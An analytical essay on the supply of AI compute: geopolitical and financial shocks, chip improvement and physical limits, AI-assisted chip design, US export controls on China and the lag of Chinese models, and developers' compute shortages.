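Even in the worst of these cases, the world would have three times as much AI compute as it had at the end of 2025. Few of the chips would wear out soon, because more than 60% of the stock would be less than a year old when the shock began, and Google assumes in its accounts that servers last six years. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States, according to Epoch AI, so a war in Asia would leave most of it untouched. The leading developers could also keep growing for a while by renting chips from other users.

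### A blockade or war around Taiwan

TSMC does nearly all advanced chip production and packaging in Taiwan. It also makes chips in Arizona, but in early 2026 it still had to send them back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to Stratechery. The most important production outside TSMC is in China, which received about a tenth of all AI compute sold since 2022, including chips from foreign companies. An interruption in Taiwan would therefore stop about 90% of new supply, and possibly more.

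US Senator Tammy Duckworth thinks China is more likely to impose an economic blockade on Taiwan than to launch a full invasion, and that it could do so in 2028 with maritime safety as the pretext (Focus Taiwan, *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028*, 2026). This is one politician's judgement, and nobody has a reliable probability for such an event. A blockade would stop exports of finished chips and imports of fuel, chemicals and spare parts. Taiwan gets 30–40% of its electricity from natural gas, nearly all of which arrives by ship.

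A blockade would not affect data centres at once, because buyers typically take three to six months to install the chips they have received. The same delay would apply to new chips once deliveries resumed. If the factories had to start again with blank wafers, about half a year would pass before they sold the first new accelerators. A six-month blockade might therefore remove up to a year of supply, or less if TSMC could save the wafers already in production.

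Destroyed factories would take far longer to replace, because a new one takes four to five years and ASML could not quickly replace hundreds of lost machines. TSMC's American factories could supply some chips sooner if Intel packaged them, but the other parts of an AI server would also be hard to get. Nvidia's Rubin system depends on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029, but the Council's article gives reasons to doubt that Taiwanese companies can expand there fast enough, including shortages of labour and water.

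A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would reduce demand for chips as well as supply. Bloomberg's economists estimate that it would shrink the world economy by more than 8%, as reported in TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026). Cloud companies would then have less money to spend on new factories elsewhere, unless governments paid for them.

### Fuel, helium and single suppliers

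The war between the United States, Israel and Iran caused a smaller shock in 2026. From the end of February, it stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, cutting off about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. Natural gas prices rose about 70% in Europe and Asia.

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) predicted in April that even a long closure would hardly affect chip production. According to the report, electricity cost TSMC about $3 billion in 2024, under 3% of its revenue, so the company could pay twice as much and still make an excellent profit. It could also outbid hospitals and other users for helium. Chip output did keep growing. Broadcom's TPU shipments, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

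The greater danger was to projects in the Gulf itself. Iran attacked data centres there and threatened Stargate UAE, a site for OpenAI with a planned capacity of more than a gigawatt. According to the Epoch AI analysis, the region would probably never have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, and developers could build many of the Gulf projects elsewhere. Gulf investors provide tens of billions of dollars a year, which is useful to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but small compared with total spending of about $1 trillion.

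Losing a supplier that nobody can replace would be much worse than paying more for gas. If the three HBM makers had equal shares and one stopped production, the supply of new accelerators would fall by about a third for as long as memory remained the scarcest part. An accident at ASML would affect supply more slowly. Factories could keep making chips with the machines they had, but chipmakers would have trouble expanding a year or two later.

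### If the money runs out

The cloud companies have less financial protection than they did a year ago. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after capital spending. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Fitzgerald. All but Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. These companies increasingly need to borrow, and lenders could lose confidence if AI revenue is disappointing.

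A reasonable model for a severe AI slump is the end of the American telecommunications boom in 2000, after which companies cut their capital spending by roughly half within a few years. If AI spending fell to half of its 2026 level while chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, buyers would add about 22 million H100-equivalents in 2027 (33 million × 0.5 × 1.3), 74% less than if the boom had continued. If spending stayed at that level, they would add 28 million in 2028.

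Two things would soften the fall. First, companies have signed contracts they can't easily leave. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. Second, chips would become cheaper. Nvidia keeps 70–75% of its sales revenue after paying its suppliers, so a GPU that sells for $40,000 may cost it about $10,000. Nvidia could halve the price and still make money. If servers account for 60% of a data centre's cost and their price fell by half, the smaller budget would buy about 31 million H100-equivalents in 2027 instead of 22 million.

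Debt could spread one company's trouble to others. Investors have committed $34.5 billion for TPUs that Anthropic will lease, and Broadcom has promised to cover up to $29 billion of the investors' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt, which Broadcom protects, and 8.5% on the part it doesn't. If a large developer failed, suppliers like Broadcom would have to pay just as their sales were falling, and lenders would probably charge all other developers higher interest.

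The chips would still be usable after a bankruptcy. Under the Anthropic agreement, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and a developer that still had money could buy or rent them at a discount.

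## Will chips keep improving, and can AI speed that up?

Better chips can partly make up for a shortage of them. To separate the quality of chips from their number, divide one growth rate by another:

gain per chip = growth in compute ÷ growth in the number of chips

Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, and the shipments' total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI. Google was moving to newer models, so the average TPU shipped was about 21% faster (2 ÷ 1.65).

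The same calculation can be done with electricity instead of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its compute grew about fourfold a year, so compute per watt rose by about a third each year. On a logarithmic scale, this efficiency gain accounts for only a fifth of OpenAI's compute growth, and the rest came from installing more hardware.

### Where the gains came from

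Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected data on 102 chips released between 2007 and 2025. For the fastest GPU of each year, they found these trends:

| Measure | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16-bit precision | 69% | 1.3 years |
| Speed per watt | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Speed per dollar | about 37% | 2.2 years |
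| Memory size | 30% | 2.7 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 30% | 2.7 years |
| Launch price | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Power rating | 9% | 8.5 years |

The figure for speed per dollar, which is the growth in speed divided by the growth in price, is higher than Epoch AI's long-run 30%. Del Sozzo and colleagues say other studies find slower progress partly because those studies include many chips that few AI developers use.

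Chips originally improved because transistors got smaller, which let designers fit more multipliers into the same area and reduced the energy each multiplication takes. For decades, the number of transistors per dollar doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* explains that, depending on the measure, this progress has already stalled or is heading for a physical limit.

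Designers also gave more of the chip to AI. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small tables of numbers. Together with hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, they made 16-bit calculations about ten times as fast. Some of the space came from circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists often need. Nvidia's 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. Designers can keep making this trade only while chips still have other circuits to remove.

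More recent gains came mostly from larger packages and shorter numbers. At the lowest precision each chip supports, the H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second and the B300 of 2025 about 14 × 10^15. The sevenfold gain breaks down like this:

2 (dies per chip) × 1.1 (speed per die) × 3.1 (4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers) ≈ 7

The dies themselves barely improved. The B300 also draws at least 1,100 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, so at equal precision it does only about 1.4 times as much work per watt, a gain of about 13% a year. That is far below the long-run trend. However, Nvidia made both chips on versions of the same manufacturing process, so the comparison provides little evidence of what smaller transistors could still add.

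Chipmakers have little room left to improve performance by using shorter numbers. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and halving its length twice would leave a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that such gains can continue, and they warn that mixing precisions in an estimate nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

Package size has more room to grow, but larger packages don't help buyers who are short of wafers. A lithography machine can print only a limited area at once, and Nvidia's dies had nearly filled it, so with its Blackwell generation Nvidia began joining two dies in each chip. Two dies do twice the work of one but also use twice the wafer area.

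Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Memory bandwidth per dollar has risen 5.6% a year, while the number of 16-bit operations a GPU can perform for each byte it reads has grown 30% a year, or more than a hundredfold since 2007. Faster HBM and better links between chips therefore matter a great deal. When 72 GPUs are connected closely enough to share one model, each reads only part of the weights. But such systems also bring new faults. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) lists unreliability and downtime in the rack's internal connections among the problems of Nvidia's first 72-GPU system.

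### Are chips near their useful limit?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks useful chip improvements are almost over. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a December 2025 essay, Dettmers argues that GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Designers then added a series of features that can each be added only once, including Tensor Cores, HBM, and 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Dettmers helped develop low-precision methods and concludes from that research that going below 4 bits will mean trading speed against memory.

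The physical part of the argument is that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel from memory to the circuits that use it, and a larger memory is on average further away. A designer could easily put far more multipliers on a chip, but the memory couldn't supply them with data fast enough. Dettmers expected improvements to whole racks to run out in 2026 or 2027 and the scaling of AI models to last one or two more years.

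He combines this with a general claim that linear progress needs exponential resources. While GPUs were getting exponentially better, developers could improve their models at a roughly steady cost. Once GPUs stop improving, the cost itself has to grow exponentially. (Dettmers also requires AGI to do physical work, which makes his target harder to reach than the one most forecasters use.)

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU programs at the cloud company Together AI, replied that developers waste most of their hardware. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and inference often less than 10%. Fu also pointed out that the models of late 2025 had been trained on older chips, so nobody had yet seen what clusters of more than 100,000 new ones could produce.

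Raising the share of peak performance that chips reach in training from 20% to 40% would double a developer's training compute without new chips. If compute triples each year, that is worth about seven and a half months of growth. Inference has less room for improvement than its low utilization suggests, because a chip waiting for memory can't use its idle multipliers. Some of Fu's spare capacity is therefore the same excess that Dettmers calls useless.

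Nvidia's Rubin is an early test of Dettmers's prediction. Each of its dies performs 2.5 times as many 4-bit operations per second as a B300 die, with no further cut in precision. Rubin uses smaller transistors and probably also benefits from moving some supporting circuits onto separate dies. According to Shan and colleagues, whose analysis relies on Nvidia's own performance claims, a full Rubin rack delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the GB200. These gains make it hard to argue that meaningful improvement has ended. But Dettmers expected better HBM and another year or two of rack-level gains, so his prediction that they will then run out is still untested.

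Epoch AI found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. This is better evidence for Fu's view. The capacity estimate combines chip sales with an index of measured inference performance, and it implies that improvements other than 8-bit compute multiplied useful output by a further 1.8.

Agents benefit from these improvements because they need so much memory. The system stores intermediate results for the earlier text of a conversation in a KV cache to avoid recalculating them. As SemiAnalysis explains, long conversations fill the HBM, so the operator has to move some of this data to ordinary memory or solid-state drives and bring it back efficiently. More memory and better caching software can therefore let the same arithmetic capacity serve more agents. 4-bit calculations can also increase the number of agents served,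 but a count of 8-bit compute doesn't include that gain. The ratio of 1.8 combines the effects of Fu's better software and the newer hardware.

If the gain came entirely from better use of existing chips, it couldn't last long. A system running at 20% of what its hardware allows can improve fivefold at most, which would take less than three years at 1.8-fold a year. A system starting at 10% could improve tenfold at most, which would take about four years.

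AI can do some of the software work too. In a January 2026 debate with Dettmers, Fu said that AI agents could already help write GPU kernels, the small programs that run individual operations on a chip (described in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, 2026). Experts find kernels especially hard to write. In August, OpenAI reported that AI-written code for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on Jalapeño as code by human experts. If those parts took half of the total running time, a 1.8-times speedup in them would make the whole model only about 1.3 times as fast.

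The record so far fits both sides of the general claim about resources. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Dettmers would expect this steady progress while compute grows exponentially. But the pace is more than twice the 6 points a year for models without reasoning, so a new method produced more progress from the same kind of resources.

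### How much room physics leaves

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* examined 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all of their progress. Assuming transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, its model predicts that GPU progress will stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic.

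The H100's ordinary cores reach about 7 × 10^13, which leaves room for a 1.5- to 15-fold gain. But its Tensor Cores already reach about 5 × 10^14 in a slightly less precise 32-bit format. Specialised circuits can evidently get much more out of each transistor than the model predicts, though its estimate of when transistors will stop shrinking may still be right.

Energy sets a more basic limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. Real chips use vastly more because they have to switch transistors reliably and charge the wires between them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) added up these energy uses for conventional chips and estimated that efficiency could rise about 200-fold from the level of processors then in use.

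years until the limit = ln 200 ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

If efficiency grew 30% a year, it would reach the limit after 20 years, around 2043, or after 12 years at the long-run trend of 55% a year. The estimate is uncertain, and reaching the limit may be too expensive. Still, for forecasts of AGI by 2035, slower and more expensive progress is a greater risk than physics halting efficiency gains first.

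Chip research has been getting harder for decades. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This supports Dettmers's view of diminishing returns, and it is also the best reason to ask whether AI could do the extra research.

### What AI did for Jalapeño

OpenAI's chip is the most prominent test so far of whether AI can speed up chip design. In June 2026, OpenAI said that its models had accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process", and that it believed nine months from initial design to tape-out was a record for an advanced chip of this kind. In August, it said that AI had helped engineers explore ways to build the circuits and had shortened the repeated cycles of designing, measuring and verifying them. It said AI had also improved the arithmetic circuits,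 so more computing power fitted on the chip.

Verification means checking, mostly in simulation, that a design does what its engineers intended. Much of this work is writing and running tests, which suits AI agents well because a program can immediately report whether a test has passed. Mistakes that remain at tape-out are costly because correcting one may require another manufacturing run.

Roach (2026) writes in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI halved the typical development time for a chip, and that other companies have already asked how. 新智元's *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”！AI自己设计，9个月流片* (2026) puts the usual time for a high-performance custom chip at 18 to 24 months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told CNBC that the time saved "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits.

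Shan and colleagues give about 16 months for the same project because they count from when OpenAI began hiring the team. OpenAI's nine months run from February 2025 to the November 2025 tape-out, so roughly seven months of recruiting and early planning came before what it calls initial design. Both figures can be correct, but the choice between them affects the comparison with other chips, since 16 months is only a little less than 18.

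It is also unclear how much of the saving came from AI, because nobody designed the same chip without it for comparison. Shan and colleagues accept that AI sped up the work, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. The team's leader, Richard Ho, spent nearly nine years on Google's TPUs. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) and Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* also point to Broadcom's expertise, including in networking and packaging.

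### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google began using AI in chip design several years earlier. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described a neural network, later named AlphaChip, that arranges the large components of a circuit block. It places them one at a time on a grid, and a program then scores the finished layout:

reward = −(wire length + *a* × congestion + *b* × density)

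The weights *a* and *b* set how much crowded wiring and crowded components count against a layout. Over many attempts, the network learns to place components to raise the score, and it can apply what it has learned to new blocks. Google's researchers reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers. 新智元 notes that Google has since used AlphaChip for three generations of TPU.

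Other specialists doubted the result. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method in 2023 and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique based on random changes, usually outperformed it. Google's researchers replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had not first trained the network on earlier blocks, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too soon. *Nature* investigated the original paper and let it stand with an addendum.

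The strongest criticism of AlphaChip is that outsiders can't repeat the test on the TPU designs, which Google keeps secret. Google's best reply is that its engineers keep choosing the tool for chips the company depends on. The dispute matters little for AGI timelines, because the reported gain is modest and layout is only one step in a long design process. Google reported that AlphaChip shortened the wires in its sixth-generation TPU blocks by about 6% compared with human layouts, which is a useful improvement.

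Design automation has since spread to more of those steps. Synopsys and Cadence, the main suppliers of chip-design software, have sold tools that use machine learning to search for better settings for years. In February 2026 Cadence introduced an agent that writes circuit descriptions and tests and looks for the causes of failures, claiming productivity gains of up to tenfold on such work. Goldie and Mirhoseini have left to found Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $300 million in January 2026 to automate chip design. Anthropic's young chip team is using Claude in the same way. There are no public figures yet for how many months these tools cut from a complete project.

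### The months AI can't remove yet

Even a design finished overnight would still have to go through the factory. Jalapeño's schedule, from the first hiring to the point at which SemiAnalysis expects most of the output, looks roughly like this:

| Stage | Dates | Length | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and early planning | mid-2024 to early 2025 | 7 months | A little |
| Design and verification | early to late 2025 | 9 months | Most of it |
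| Fabrication, packaging and first tests | November 2025 to June 2026 | 7 months | Mainly the tests |
| Revision, software and growing production | June 2026 to late 2027 | 17 months | Software and debugging |

If ordinary design would have taken 18 months, OpenAI's faster design work cut the whole project from about 49 months to 40. Eliminating the remaining nine months of design would cut it to about 31.

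Shortening chip design by nine months would be useful. If chips improve 30% a year, a chip that arrives nine months sooner gains about 22% relative to the chips it competes with. With compute tripling each year, a 22% gain across a whole fleet equals about two months of growth. Developers overlap their projects, as OpenAI does with its second and third chips, so a shorter design stage makes every generation arrive earlier but doesn't necessarily reduce the time between generations.

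### Two loops through hardware

AI could help make better chips, or more of them, which could in turn produce better AI. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describe two such hardware loops, besides one through software alone. In the chip-technology loop, AI improves the design of chips and the processes used to make them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more chips by building and running more factories and equipment.

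Each loop can turn only as fast as its slowest step. If every turn doubles the available compute and the next can't start until the last has finished, then

yearly growth = 2^(1 ÷ length of a turn in years)

Each cycle of the chip-technology loop takes at least about nine months, even with instant design and no testing, because manufacturing takes half a year and installation takes three months. Doubling every nine months would mean 2.5-fold growth a year, which is how fast new compute is already growing. Doubling every 40 months, the time Jalapeño actually took, would mean growth of only 23% a year. A new manufacturing process takes longer than a new design because engineers have to run real wafers, wait months for the results and try again.

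The chip-production loop is slower still. A leading-edge factory takes five years to plan and build, so doubling output each cycle would give growth of 15% a year. AI could help with planning and permits, but workers would still have to pour concrete and install machines, and EUV machines are already scarce. Robots could eventually do this work, but the factories to make them would have to be built first.

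Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the software loop first, then chip technology and finally chip production. Dettmers rejects the hardware part and argues that even a superintelligence wouldn't speed up the development, manufacture or testing of HBM. That goes too far, because AI could help memory makers waste less in the factories they already have. If each of the 12 layers in an HBM stack succeeded 99.5% of the time instead of 99%, the share of working stacks would rise from 89% to 94%, and the same wafers would yield 6% more memory.

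Gains like that don't require building anything new and could arrive within months, but they end once nearly every stack works. New chip designs offer larger gains but take longer. At Jalapeño's pace, a project that starts in January 2027 will reach high-volume production around May 2030, or around August 2029 if AI does all the design work instantly.

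## What happens to developers who cannot get enough chips?

Some developers already have far fewer chips than they want, and their results are direct evidence of how closely AI capability follows compute. Chinese developers have had the longest shortage, because since 2022 the US government has restricted which chips they can buy.

### What China can buy

The rules changed several times in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It let Nvidia seek case-by-case approval to sell China the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. The US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

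Few of these chips have reached Chinese data centres. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. China's shortage is now partly its own government's choice. The government wants to depend less on US technology and had withheld approval for large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong, about as much compute as SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025.

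Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy advanced Nvidia processors could also rent time on them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. BIS issued a rule on 16 November 2026 to try to stop this. Data centre operators and chip exporters must now check who owns or controls their customers, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. It is too recent to have affected any released model, and it may not last in this form. Presidents Trump and Xi met three days after it was issued but didn't settle their dispute over AI chips, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even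 as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What China can make

Chinese chips are replacing Nvidia's in China. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate chip sales for AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports analysts' forecast of a 90% share for all Chinese suppliers combined. But the market has lost its largest foreign supplier, so 90% of it may still be a small number of chips.

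SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produces Huawei's Ascend processors without EUV machines, which ASML can't sell to China. SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes with older equipment, which costs more and ruins more dies. Memory may be an even tighter limit. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume by late November. Huawei was shipping its own HBM but didn't name the source.

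There is no reliable estimate of how much compute Chinese developers can use, but chip sales give a rough idea. China has about a tenth of the AI compute sold since 2022, and the United States has about seven times as much as China. China's share would have been 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not much more than OpenAI alone used.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most of the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese, so their lag behind the best closed models is a fair proxy for China's lag. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open and closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The open models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026, up from three months in October 2025.

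The 8-point gap suggests a lag of more than four months. The best score rises by about 14 points a year, so a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, also differ by roughly 8 points.

More recent tests of particular skills found open models up to seven months behind the frontier. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly in September.

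Would a sevenfold shortage of compute lead one to expect this? If capability depended only on effective compute, which grows about fifteenfold a year at the frontier, a developer with equally good algorithms and a seventh of the compute would be nearly nine months behind:

expected lag = ln 7 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.72 years

The measured lags of four to seven months are shorter than that, and the discrepancy is bigger for individual models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and speculatively puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25. Kimi scored 148 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150, so Kimi came close with about an eleventh of the compute. Kimi appeared nearly six months later, but algorithmic progress at the usual rate would reduce the compute required by a factor of only 1.7 in that time. Unless the GPT-5 estimate is badly wrong, something else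 must account for the remaining factor of nearly seven.

Training compute is also a poor predictor of American models' scores. Grok 4 was trained with perhaps eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored 147.

### Why the lag may be misleading

A follower can train its model to imitate a leader's stronger model by collecting that model's answers to a large number of prompts, a method called distillation. The follower then needs fewer experiments because the leader has already found out what works. Published research and hired staff have a similar effect. These savings could explain much of Kimi's efficiency, but they depend on another developer having the compute to run those experiments first.

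Chinese developers may also have more chips than official sales account for. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and says some of those chips may have gone to China. At $40,000 each, $12 billion would buy 300,000 GPUs. Chips rented abroad would add to the total.

The lag in released models does not account for models that American developers have finished but not yet released. If they typically finish a model three months before releasing it, and Chinese developers release theirs immediately, the real lag is seven to ten months, which includes the nine months expected from the compute gap.

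Benchmarks can also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can prepare for well-known tests. The longer lags on cyber tasks and furniture assembly fit this explanation. But test preparation can't explain all of the followers' apparent progress. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Epoch AI also found that GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

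These distortions all understate the lag or overstate the shortage, which makes compute look less important than it is. China's experience is therefore weak evidence that developers can do without chips, and better evidence that a shortage of this size delays a follower by four months to a year.

The shortage may also hurt Chinese companies' sales more than their models' test scores. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices explain part of the difference, since GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6.

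### Anthropic's smaller shortage

Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI but could buy any chip on the market. The size of the gap depends on the measure. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9, although OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. Epoch AI's central estimates of computing power put Anthropic at 68% of OpenAI's total, but the error ranges are wide and overlap. Press reports put Anthropic's cloud bill for the year at just over 40% of OpenAI's.

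Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI but produced models that were as good or better. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 was two points behind GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, well within the margin of error. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that by mid-June, Claude Fable 5 had the top score on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

The gap looks smaller when measured in time. OpenAI's compute was growing fourfold a year, so a company with 68% of its compute was only about three months behind. Even at 40%, the gap would be eight months. Better research, a focus on coding or a well-timed release could easily make up for three months. Anthropic's success therefore shows that a company can have the best model despite a modest compute disadvantage, but not that compute hardly matters.

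Anthropic chose to be cautious about spending. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the company was "spending somewhat less than some of the other players". Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Amodei underestimated demand and that Anthropic would probably suffer for it.

To catch up, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google in April and added CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, as a supplier. The Amazon deal was meant to bring one gigawatt of Trainium chips online within the year. Anthropic then rented Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, which added about a quarter to the compute it had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the price may have included a large premium. Anthropic's compute bill reportedly doubled from $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

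Colossus 1 was already running, but Anthropic has also contracted for 1.43 gigawatts at five sites that developers had not started building when they raised the money.

### Too many customers

Anthropic and other developers could not meet their customers' demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could produce. These chips made up about 40% of all AI compute at the end of 2025. The researchers assumed that all the chips ran Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, and that each user received at least 35 tokens per second. For each stage of answering a request, they calculated how long the arithmetic and the data movement would each take and used the longer time. They then adjusted these calculations to match 111 real tests.

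Output depends heavily on prompt length, because longer prompts leave room for fewer users on each rack. The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second for prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for prompts of 128,000 tokens, which are common when agents work on software.

One estimate of demand is based on the heaviest users. Meta's employees averaged about a million tokens of output a day, and some Apple engineers had budgets that would buy 25 million a day from Kimi K2.6. If the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI every day all used it at those rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second.

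Epoch AI found that the supply of tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. Demand would therefore gain on supply by a factor of 2.9 each year, which gives these dates for a shortage:

| Length of prompt | Supply, tokens per second | Shortage begins, low demand | Shortage begins, high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | after 4.3 years | after 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | after 3.2 years | after 5 months |
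| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | after 10 months | already begun |

The table is only a rough guide. It leaves out the other 60% of the world's compute and every customer who isn't a software engineer. The tenfold growth comes from counts of all tokens, including those from small, cheap models. Supply has also grown faster than the study assumed, at least for agents. Agent capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year to November, though tenfold growth in demand would still outpace that.

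The 30% rise in GPU rental prices and new usage limits are better evidence that a shortage had already begun. Anthropic cut customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI expects developers to reserve the largest models for work that justifies a high price, such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Those users may hardly notice, because small models soon match older large ones.

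### Customers or research?

Serving more customers can slow research even while a developer's total compute grows. Suppose a developer splits 100 units of compute evenly between research and customers, and its total triples to 300 in a year. If customers' use also triples, research gets 150 units. If customers' use quadruples to 200 units, research gets only 100, so research compute doubles instead of tripling. That would set it back by about four months. If customers' use grows fivefold, research stays at 50 units.

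Research also uses inference, so researchers and customers increasingly want the same capacity. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. That rate can't continue for long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year.

A developer that turns customers away loses revenue that would pay for its next chips. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of the price of its GPT models after the cost of serving them. On that margin, moving $1 billion worth of compute from research to customers brings in $2 billion, which could pay for twice as much research compute later. The trade is good if the developer can soon find chips to buy, but worse during a shortage, when everyone else is bidding too. A 30% rise in rental prices cancels about a year of the usual improvement in compute per dollar.

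Anthropic's rising revenue paid for more compute within months. But a developer that expects AGI to depend on a few crucial experiments might sensibly refuse to delay them in exchange for revenue, since it could lose the lead by running them a year late.

### If everyone ran short

In each of these cases, someone else had the chips that the developer lacked. Chinese developers could learn from American models, and Anthropic could rent a rival's data centre. When rental prices rose, developers with money took capacity from those with less. None of this would help in a worldwide chip shortage, because developers would have no better-supplied leader to copy and no spare data centres to rent.

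The open-model lag would be especially misleading in such a shortage because it measures the gap between two groups of developers, not how fast either is progressing. If compute growth slowed everywhere, Chinese models might stay four months behind while AGI arrived years later than it otherwise would have. They might even catch up, which could look like evidence that compute had stopped mattering.

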